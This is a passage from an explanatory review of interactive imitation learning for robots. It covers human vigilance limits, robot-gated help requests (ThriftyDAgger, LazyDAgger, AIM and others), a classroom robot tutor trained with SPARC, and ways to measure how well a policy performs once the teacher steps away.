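If the robot asks for help at exactly those 12 moments, and each request takes 20 seconds of switching and five of steering, the teacher spends 12 × 25 = 300 seconds helping and has 45 minutes left for something else. But if the robot asks 120 times, the requests take 50 minutes and robot gating saves no time. In this example, it therefore saves time only if fewer than nine in ten requests are unnecessary.

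### Rare mistakes are hard to catch

Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies, in which people detected fewer brief signals as a session went on. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second pause every five minutes also helped considerably.

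*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that the decline typically begins within 15 minutes, and can begin as early as eight minutes in under very demanding conditions. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* describes similar problems in controllers, who are less alert in quiet periods and respond more slowly when automation handles routine tasks. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes drivers of automated cars drifting from monitoring to other activities.

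*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) describes a laboratory task that closely resembles a teacher's veto. Dots moved towards an object in the middle of a screen and normally turned away before reaching it. When a dot failed to turn, the participant had to press a button to prevent a collision. In one condition half of the relevant dots failed to turn, and in the other only 6% did. Each condition lasted about half an hour.

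When failures were frequent, people missed 29% of them in the first block and about 17% in later blocks. When failures were rare, the miss rate rose from 40% to as much as 76% in the last block. The 76% is imprecise because each person had only two failures per block in the rare condition, but the gap between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

These figures are a problem for a method like SPARC, which treats silence as approval. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions and half are wrong. A teacher who misses 17% of the mistakes lets 85 through. After more training, only 60 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, but the teacher now misses 76% of them and lets 46 through. The robot makes about an eighth as many mistakes, but the number recorded as approved falls by less than half. Overrides fall from 415 to 14, so anyone who judges the robot by its override rate will think it has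 improved much more than it has.

A real teacher may do better than this, because the dots were monotonous and someone who misses a robot's mistake often gets feedback by seeing the glass break. But the research gives no reason to assume that a teacher's attention stays constant. Klein and Feltmate find that observers often become more reluctant to report a signal over time. Researchers still dispute whether observers also become worse at recognising signals. A teacher who became more reluctant to intervene would let doubtful proposals pass, and SPARC would reward every one of them.

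### Asking when unsure

A robot that detects when it needs help could spare the teacher from watching it constantly. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, built such a system for a simulated car on a busy highway. The car drove at a fixed 60 mph and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right.

Before each action, the program makes two checks. First, the distance from the current situation to the most similar one the teacher has demonstrated must be less than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. Second, the policy's confidence in its choice must exceed its average confidence when it chose wrongly on examples held back from training. If it made three wrong choices, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.6. If either check fails, the car pauses and asks for a demonstration.

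In the full method, the teacher can also correct the car after it has acted by naming the action it should have chosen. Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of deciding when to teach.

| Who chose the moments | Demonstrations | Time in collision when driving alone |
|---|---|---|
| the teacher, by guessing what the car needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| the car, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
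| the car, with several thresholds set from its errors | 504 | 1.9% |
| the teacher, by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| the car and the teacher together | 703 | 0% |

The car with several thresholds needed the least teaching, but it stopped requesting help while it was still hitting other vehicles. Its confidence was high when it made those mistakes, so neither check caught them, and only the teacher's corrections removed them.

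Teaching by correction alone demanded constant attention. The researchers had to slow the simulator from five frames per second to two so that the teacher could keep up, and the car had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 under the combined method. The teacher also had to keep watching with the combined method. Although the car requested 83% of all demonstrations, the teacher initiated 73% of the last 100. Mistakes were rare by then, and vigilance research suggests that people miss more of them when they are rare. One of the two researchers did all the teaching, so the study can't show how an ordinary teacher would cope.

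### What an interruption costs

Early in training, the car would have asked for help almost constantly. Chernova and Veloso began with about a minute of uninterrupted demonstration because the teacher preferred that to frequent pauses. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, put a price on those pauses:

burden = L × C + D

C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the person performs, with one action as the unit of time. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and take 20L + 20 units of time. Two takeovers of ten actions each involve four switches and take 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40, although the person performs 20 actions in both cases.

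LazyDAgger modifies SafeDAgger, an earlier method that trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. SafeDAgger gives the teacher control when the classifier predicts that it would, and returns control to the robot as soon as the prediction changes. LazyDAgger gives the teacher control on the same condition, but returns it only when the difference between the robot's proposed action and the teacher's actual action falls below a smaller threshold. This keeps control from switching back and forth rapidly, just as a heating thermostat switches less often if it turns on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

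LazyDAgger reduced switching by 46 to 79% on three simulated locomotion tasks with a trained program as the teacher, and its agents performed at least as well as SafeDAgger's when acting alone. The researchers then had a person help a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, without training it further.

| Ten attempts with each method | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| successes, with help | 2 | 8 |
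| switches | 53 | 21 |
| human actions | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger's burden, 21L + 43, is lower than 53L + 34 whenever a switch takes more than about 28% as long as an action (L > 0.28). In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help although its action was far from the right one.

### Asking for help with familiar problems

A robot may know a situation well and still be bad at it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give the example of fitting a ring over a cylinder, which every demonstration includes and which leaves little room for error. Their program asks for help if a situation fails either of two tests:

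- *Novelty* is how much five copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, disagree about what to do.
- *Risk* is 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will finish the task from here, with later success counting for slightly less.

The user chooses a budget, such as 1%, and the program sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has visited exceed it. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to their own and the risk has fallen below its median.

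After 10,000 training steps on the simulated ring task, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 with HG-DAgger, where the person chooses when to take over. It succeeded in 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger. Removing either test from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49.

However, the budget limits how often the robot asks for help, not how long the person then steers. By the researchers' counts, the person controlled about 4,150 of the 10,000 steps with ThriftyDAgger and 1,700 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's robot therefore had more than twice as many corrections to learn from, which may explain part of its lead. On a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions than HG-DAgger, but its robot did no better without help (52 successes against 56).

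In the user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots at once. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play the game.

| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| tasks the robots finished, with help | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
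| card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| seconds spent steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

Judged by steering time, ThriftyDAgger saved 31% compared with HG-DAgger. But HG-DAgger also required attention between takeovers, for 793 seconds in all, and on that basis the saving is 54%. (Part of the difference arises because the display of all three robots ran more slowly.)

People reported more mental demand and frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. With HG-DAgger, they found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots, while SafeDAgger kept interrupting their game with requests that seemed alike. Supervision can therefore be unpleasant even when the robot asks for help. Watching three robots at once is also unusually hard, so these results may favour robot gating more than a test with one robot would.

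### Predicting when a person would step in

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a program to predict human takeovers. Their method, AIM, resembles PVP with the signs reversed. Wherever the teacher's and robot's actions differ substantially, it moves the value of the teacher's action towards −1 and the value of the robot's action towards +1, so a high value means a teacher would probably intervene. Q-learning spreads these values to earlier steps, which lets the robot ask for help before it makes a mistake. In the first two drives, the teacher decides when to take over. After that, the robot asks for help whenever the value is in the top 5% of values for situations it has visited, and it resumes control once its action is close enough to the teacher's.

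The researchers tested AIM in the MetaDrive simulator, using a trained program as the teacher instead of a person. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the teacher's time, and watching counted as much as steering.

| Method | Steps the teacher controlled | All training steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
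| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM made the best use of this budget, but whether it saved effort depends on how tiring it is to watch. If watching a step takes w times as much effort as controlling one, PVP's teacher does 400 + 1,600w units of work and AIM's does about 1,900. The two are equal when w is 0.94, so AIM was more work than PVP for a person who finds watching even a little easier than driving, though it produced a better driver. This count leaves out the effort of switching between watching and controlling. The test also had no human participants, and Cai and colleagues assume the teacher is always right, so it doesn't show how much effort AIM would save a person.

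The table also shows that AIM's car drove about 5,800 training steps with nobody watching, which is harmless in a simulator but would be hard to justify on a road.

### Passing the takeovers to a machine

UniIntervene++, the October 2026 system by Lin and colleagues, gives most takeovers to a learned agent and keeps a person as a backup. The agent chooses among three controllers: the policy in training, a program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that follows a plan for the task, such as reopening the gripper and trying the grasp again. It learns from the task's reward, minus a penalty for using either program and for running any controller for a long time.

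Across five real tasks, people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. The trained robots succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% under HIL-SERL. Machines or people still intervened on 56% of steps. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

Much of this depends on the program that contains the task plan. When Lin and colleagues removed it, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Preparing such a program also takes work, which the count of human-controlled steps does not include.

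It also leaves out the work of watching. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and the person was in control for 0.30% of that time, or about 24 seconds. Most takeovers came early, when the inexperienced policy reached unsafe states. Someone who has to catch the last of these states faces an extreme version of the dot task. A person who stops watching can no longer guarantee to stop a dangerous action.

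Every robot-gated method involves this trade-off. As Wan and colleagues put it, the machine has to ask for help early enough to avoid failure but selectively enough to limit human effort. The more selective it is, the more it relies on its own estimate of when it is wrong. Both the highway car and the fabric robot made mistakes without asking for help.

### Waiting for approval or acting after a delay

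Even when a teacher reviews every action, the system needs a rule for what to do if the teacher doesn't respond. SPARC acts if the teacher hasn't responded within two seconds. In Chernova and Veloso's study, the car requests help and then waits until the teacher answers or the traffic changes to a situation it recognises.

A robot that waits for a distracted teacher loses time, but it doesn't do anything dangerous or learn anything false. With SPARC, if the teacher looks away for a minute, up to 30 actions go ahead and the program credits them all. Chernova and Veloso point out that waiting also lets one person teach several robots, because an unsure robot stays put until the teacher gets to it. However, some tasks don't allow for the delay. LazyDAgger and the highway car both assume that the world can pause while the robot waits, which isn't true of real traffic.

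A delay lets the work continue without a click from the teacher, but it can be slow. Waiting two seconds for each of 500 good proposals to pass takes almost 17 minutes. A teacher who could approve each one with a click in one second would finish in half the time, but would have to click 500 times.

Requiring those clicks would not necessarily keep the teacher alert. Klein and Feltmate describe a common attention test in which people press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The typical error is pressing the key for that digit too, and a recent analysis they cite links such errors to a bias towards responding. A teacher who has approved 200 good actions in a row could similarly approve a bad one.

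A designer could combine the two rules. The robot would wait for approval when an action is unfamiliar or hard to reverse, and otherwise act after a delay. The dishwasher robot would wait before releasing a wine glass but put away a spoon after two seconds. The teacher would approve fewer actions and have more reason to look at each one. But the robot would need to recognise which actions are hard to reverse. If it confidently mistook a wine glass for a spoon, the owner would have only two seconds to notice the mistake.

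## Whether the robot behaves the same after the teacher lets go

When a teacher reviews every action a robot proposes, the robot looks better than its policy is. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time and the teacher corrects nine in ten mistakes. Out of 1,000 proposed actions, 200 are mistakes, of which the teacher corrects 180 and the robot carries out 20. The robot and teacher together are right 98% of the time, but once the teacher leaves, the error rate rises from 2% to 20%.

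If e is the share of proposals that are wrong and c is the share of those that the teacher catches, the visible error rate is

e × (1 − c)

A visible mistake rate of 2% fits the policy and teacher above. It also fits a policy that is right 60% of the time with a teacher who catches 95% of its mistakes, and a policy that is right 98% of the time with a teacher who catches none. The more mistakes the teacher catches, the less the robot's visible behaviour reveals about the policy. The teacher makes a bigger difference over a whole task. The policy above gets twenty steps in a row right about 67% of the time with its teacher, and about 1% of the time without. Without the teacher, it may be right on less than 80% of steps, since uncorrected mistakes lead the robot into situations it never met in training.

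In *HiFun*, Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms with many-jointed hands to do jobs such as pulling a thin tool out of foam. Every successful correction by the operator finished the task, so success during training could not show whether the policy had become good. They tracked how often the operator stepped in, then tested each policy without the operator in 50 trials per task. With their own method, interventions fell towards zero within an hour, and the robots succeeded in 98.3% of the test trials across six tasks.

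A version of HIL-SERL with the same operator controls still needed frequent help after an hour, and it succeeded in 13.7% of trials on its own. When the task was to lift a tool out of a tray, the arm reached the right place in 40% of trials, but the robot never got the tool out. During training, the operator could start a ready-made finger movement with a button, while the policy had to learn the finger movements. One hour may have been too short for HIL-SERL with such complicated hands, since it had reached 100% success with simpler grippers.

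### A robot tutor in two primary schools

*From Evaluating to Teaching* took its running example from a classroom experiment, which *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* reports in full. Children aged 8 to 10 at two schools in Plymouth, England, played a game about food webs on a large touchscreen, with a small humanoid robot facing them. They fed ten animals by dragging them to plants or to other animals, and a round ended when three animals ran out of energy. The robot could move an animal towards its food as a hint, draw attention to something on the screen, repeat the rules, or congratulate or encourage the child. Each child played four rounds and took a test on what eats what before the first round, after the second and after the fourth.

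The 75 children were split into three groups of 25. Children with the *passive* robot got instructions but no help during the game. With the *supervised* robot, a teacher used SPARC to control and train it as they played. With the *autonomous* robot, the software accepted every proposal after a short delay, without anyone reviewing it. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who knew little about machine learning and did not know the hypotheses, though she later became a co-author of the paper. After two practice sessions, the team reset the robot and she taught it from scratch. She taught for a little over three hours across the 25 sessions, about twice the time given in the 2018 position paper.

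The program described each moment with 210 features, each a number between 0 and 1, such as an animal's energy, the distance between two animals or the time since the child last touched something. Three hours of teaching cannot cover that many combinations, so whenever the teacher selected one of the 655 actions on her tablet, she also marked the features that had prompted it. The program stored the action, the values of those features and a reward of 1, and treated the other features as irrelevant to that example. If she rejected an action the program proposed, the program stored it with a reward of −1.

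Twice a second, the program compared the current situation with its stored examples. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot Deployment*, who adapted the method for a fitness coach, give the measure of similarity as

similarity = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / (number of features)

For each action, the program finds the most similar example and multiplies the similarity by that example's reward. It proposes the action with the highest result if that result exceeds a threshold.

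Suppose a mouse's energy is 0.2, and the teacher moves it towards some wheat and marks two features, its energy and its distance from the wheat. Later the mouse's energy is 0.9 and nothing else has changed. The similarity between the two situations is 1 − 0.7²/2 ≈ 0.76 on the two marked features. On all 210 features it would be 1 − 0.7²/210 ≈ 0.998, and the robot would offer wheat to a full mouse almost as readily as to a hungry one.

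A log of the first minute with the 23rd child shows how much proposed and executed actions could still differ near the end of training. The robot made eight proposals: five congratulations, two encouragements and a reminder of the rules. The teacher accepted two, told the robot to wait four times, and twice moved an animal instead. She also ordered a congratulation a second and a half after refusing one. The child therefore received two hints about food that the robot had not proposed, though anyone watching the child's side of the screen would have credited the robot with them. This is only one minute with one child, and the robot's later proposals might have changed had it acted on the earlier ones.

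### What carried over

The autonomous robot used only kinds of action the teacher had demonstrated. Both robots almost never moved an animal away from another, and both congratulated and encouraged children more than they reminded them of the rules or drew their attention to something. However, the robots differed in how often they did each of these things.

The researchers compared the two robots with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. They took a value above 3 as evidence of a difference, below 1/3 as evidence of no difference, and anything between as inconclusive.

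| Kind of action | Difference in frequency | Difference in timing |
|---|---|---|
| congratulate | 37.8 | 0.20 |
| encourage | 51,000 | 0.21 |
| remind of the rules | 1,600 | 0.13 |
| move an animal close to another | 21.7 | 0.15 |
| draw attention | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Four of the five kinds of action differed in frequency between the two robots. The result for the fifth was inconclusive, so the study did not establish a match for any of them. In their 2018 paper, which came out before the final results, Senft and colleagues relied on a chart to describe the two robots' distributions of actions as similar. That description is fair if it means that the same kinds of action were common or rare under both robots, but it is misleading about how often a child would hear each one.

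The researchers suspect the learning method of causing the difference. A stored example that resembles a common moment in the game can trigger its action repeatedly, while other examples are rarely used. A simpler cause is that the autonomous robot also carried out the proposals the teacher would have refused. Judging by the number of actions in the timing analysis, it acted about 14% more often than the supervised robot.

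Timing carried over much better. The researchers measured the time between each action and the child's last successful feeding. Most kinds of action had their own typical delay, and for all five kinds the Bayes factors favour no difference between the robots. The program has no explicit model of time, but some of its 210 numbers fade gradually after an event, so it can detect that a feeding happened a few seconds ago.

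Neither measure would detect a robot that gave the right kind of hint at the right moment but about the wrong animal. The researchers acknowledge that they could not describe the whole policy and used these measures as a proxy. A stricter test would give the final policy the situations recorded in the supervised sessions and compare its choices with the teacher's. When testing on a session, it would leave out that session's examples so that the program could not look up the answer.

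### Same effect, different behaviour

The supervised and autonomous robots had much the same effect on how children played. Children discovered more of the 25 correct feedings with either one than with the passive robot (Bayes factors of 512 and 246, respectively), and the supervised and autonomous groups did not differ (0.15). Rounds lasted longer with the supervised robot than with the passive one (118). The autonomous robot showed the same trend, but its Bayes factor of 2.90 was just below the threshold. The overall test of round length was also inconclusive, partly because rounds often ended after two and a quarter minutes, when animals that had never eaten died together.

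The knowledge tests showed no benefit from either the supervised or the autonomous robot, so trying more feedings did not lead children to learn more. Each child's gain was the share of what they did not know at the start that they had learned by the end. For example, a child who rises from 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale with a maximum of 1 has gained 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.13. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, and the Bayes factor of 0.15 favours no difference.

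Equal effects are weak evidence of equal behaviour, because all three robots produced the same learning even though one of them gave no help. The results for play are more informative, but the study did not test a robot that encouraged children at random, and the researchers concede that a random or hand-written policy might have done as well. Some of the benefit may come from hearing a robot say anything encouraging.

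### A teacher who refused good suggestions

The team expected the teacher to accept more proposals as the robot learned, and to refuse fewer and start fewer actions herself. All three counts stayed roughly flat across the 25 sessions, but she described a change in her diary. In the first three sessions she dismissed more proposals than she wanted to, and by the third she was "skipping/cancelling all" to be safe. From about the fourth session she paid the proposals more attention, and from the twelfth she began to trust them. She said her workload fell, and by then she could type notes on a laptop at the start of a session while keeping an eye on the tablet. But she admitted that she still tended to refuse proposals "even when they are valid".

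The researchers attribute most of this to the pace of the proposals, which sometimes came too fast for her to judge. This makes the refusal rate hard to use as a measure of what the robot has learned, and here a flat rate may have hidden a policy that was improving. Each refusal was also stored in the robot's memory as a −1, so refusing good proposals taught the robot that some valid actions were wrong. This could have contributed to the differences in frequency, though nobody has tested it.

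The study had only one teacher, so we cannot separate the effects of SPARC from those of her habits. A more trusting teacher might have accepted more of the robot's suggestions and trained it to behave differently. In *HiFun*, three operators trained the robots, and their final success rates differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points. But whether a screw is tight is a matter of fact, whereas two good teachers may well disagree about when a child needs encouragement.

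The autonomous sessions also could start only after all the supervised ones had finished, so anything that changed at the schools in the meantime, such as what the children had heard from classmates, affected only one group. Choosing the children at random for each session doesn't remove this problem. Another problem is that the comparison is between the finished policy and the teacher's behaviour over the whole of training, including the sessions in which she was still getting used to her role. Freezing the policy at the end and switching the teacher's control on and off in alternate sessions would address both problems. The problem raised earlier would take several teachers, each with their own robot, to address.

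### A coach that never learned to keep quiet

Winkle and colleagues did the same with a fitness instructor and a robot that coached people on a treadmill through the British "Couch to 5km" running programme. Nine people completed the 11-week study. At first, the instructor supervised the robot while it learned what kind of support suited each runner, such as praise, a joke or a prompt to speed up. Near the end, the researchers switched it to autonomous mode without telling the runners, and it led 28 sessions with nobody correcting it.

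Here the mix of actions carried over well, judging by a chart. The robot also treated people differently. For two runners whom the instructor had singled out as needing different support, its mixes of actions differed significantly, while a robot following hand-written rules treated them almost identically. (The researchers warn that two good sessions can have quite different mixes, because a tired runner needs something different from a fresh one.)

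The robot's timing did not carry over from training to autonomous mode. When the researchers first ran the policy autonomously, it made a suggestion every time it received new data, twice a second. It had never learned that doing nothing could be right. During training, the instructor could refuse suggestions, and a built-in limit of one every ten seconds kept them from overwhelming the instructor. For the autonomous sessions, the researchers lengthened the minimum interval to 30 seconds, so the sensible pauses the runners experienced were programmed rather than learned.

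The classroom robot matched its teacher's timing but not how often the teacher chose each action. The coach, which used a closely related learning method, matched the mix of actions but not their timing. Any single measure of resemblance could have missed one of these faults, and the team found the coach's timing fault only because they ran the policy without its instructor.

### What the teacher thinks the robot knows

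The teacher usually decides when to stop guiding the robot, based on what they think it has learned. A teacher who overestimates the robot's learning lets it start work too early, and one who underestimates it wastes time on lessons the robot doesn't need.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, measured the gap directly. People taught a learner to sort objects into three bins by demonstrating where each one went. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Afterwards the teachers rated how well the learner had understood each rule, and the researchers computed

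gap = teacher's rating − learner's actual accuracy

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A teacher who gives 0.9 to a learner with an accuracy of 0.5 has a gap of 0.4, an overestimate.

They tested a remedy in which the learner indicated the bin it predicted for an object as soon as the teacher picked that object up. If the learner gives a 70% probability to "always the nearest bin" and 30% to "always the same shape", it will indicate the nearest bin. A teacher who sees this happen with an outer-ring object knows which rule needs more examples.

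In an online study, 87 people taught once without this feedback and then once with it. The researchers gave them three kinds of learner.

| Learner | Effect of feedback on the gap | Effect on what it learned |
|---|---|---|
| open-minded about the rules | narrower for both rules | none |
| strongly inclined to use the nearest bin | no significant change | better |
| unable to perceive shape | narrower for the outer ring | worse |

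Feedback could give teachers a better picture of the learner without improving their teaching. The open-minded learner did no better when its teachers had feedback, but they judged its performance more accurately. The learner that could not perceive shape had no way to learn the second rule. With feedback, its teachers spent more examples on that rule before they realised this, which left the learner slightly confused, but they were less likely to assign it to sort by shape. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though practice alone would not easily explain why the effects varied with the learner.

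Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach a physical robot that used its gaze to indicate the bin. Nobody told them what the gaze meant. Nine worked it out, and they taught better and had a narrower gap for the inner-ring rule. The others thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and feedback made no difference to them. The groups are small, but a designer could avoid the problem by explaining the gaze in one sentence.

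*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) warns that feedback based on a robot's performance often neglects what the teacher intended, which leads to misaligned results. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) proposes that the robot also estimate how its teacher sees it, and includes a plan to count how often teachers wrongly believe the learner has understood a rule. That count reflects the practical danger better than the average gap between what teachers believe the learner understands and what it does understand, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average.

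### Letting go in stages

A display of the robot's intentions shows only its next action, and a teacher who watches for an hour sees only the situations that arise in that hour. The most direct way to learn more is to run the robot without the teacher's input. A short trial is enough to expose a bad policy, since a robot that is right 80% of the time will almost certainly make a mistake within 20 actions. Rare failures take far longer to find. On five of its six tasks, *HiFun* succeeded in all 50 trials, but a robot that fails 6% of the time would still have about a 1 in 22 chance of completing 50 trials without a failure.

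A trial run should also test what matters for the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person correcting a policy never sees all of it, and that the trained policy may solve a task differently than that person does. If a robot has to pick up a bottle, a different grasp is fine as long as it works. A robot tutor has no such independent standard, so a departure from the teacher's behaviour deserves a closer look.

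If a trial run could do harm, the next best evidence is the record of proposed actions. Someone needs to check that record, because the overrides include only the mistakes the teacher caught. In the opening example, the teacher overrode 180 proposals and 820 went ahead. If a second person reviewed a random quarter of those 820, or 205, they would find about five mistakes. Multiplying by four gives 20 missed mistakes, and adding the 180 overrides gives the true total of 200. The review should also include some of the overrides, because the classroom teacher's refusals show that not every override marks a mistake.

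Recent robot studies increasingly report dependence on the teacher and success alone as separate results. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracks the share of steps under human control over the last five attempts:

share = (human-controlled steps in five attempts) / (all steps in five attempts)

Adding up the steps from all attempts before calculating the share under human control keeps one short rescue from dominating the result. If a person controls all 20 steps of one attempt and none of the 400 steps in four others, the share is about 5%, whereas averaging the five attempts' shares would give 20%. The study then measures the success of the finished policy separately. By contrast, *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for a rival system called Sirius. This is evidence that the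 robot came to depend less on people, but *ARMADA*'s rate also started higher because its procedure for rewinding the robot after a failure required more human control at first. A falling rate does not measure how well the robot would perform without human help.

Lin and colleagues combined the two measures during training by testing the policy at several checkpoints and comparing the results with its share of control. *LEADOR* (Winkle and Senft, 2021) builds a gradual handover into the design of social robots. An expert such as a therapist helps design the robot, then teaches it live as it takes over.

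The teacher can also hand over control one type of action at a time. Senft and colleagues suggested in 2018 that different types of action could need different forms of approval. The classroom robot might have congratulated children freely but still needed the teacher's approval to give hints. For harmless actions, the software could also carry out a random half of the proposals without review. With the policy that is right 80% of the time, reviewed actions would be right 98% of the time and unreviewed ones 80%, and the teacher would discover the difference while still in the room.
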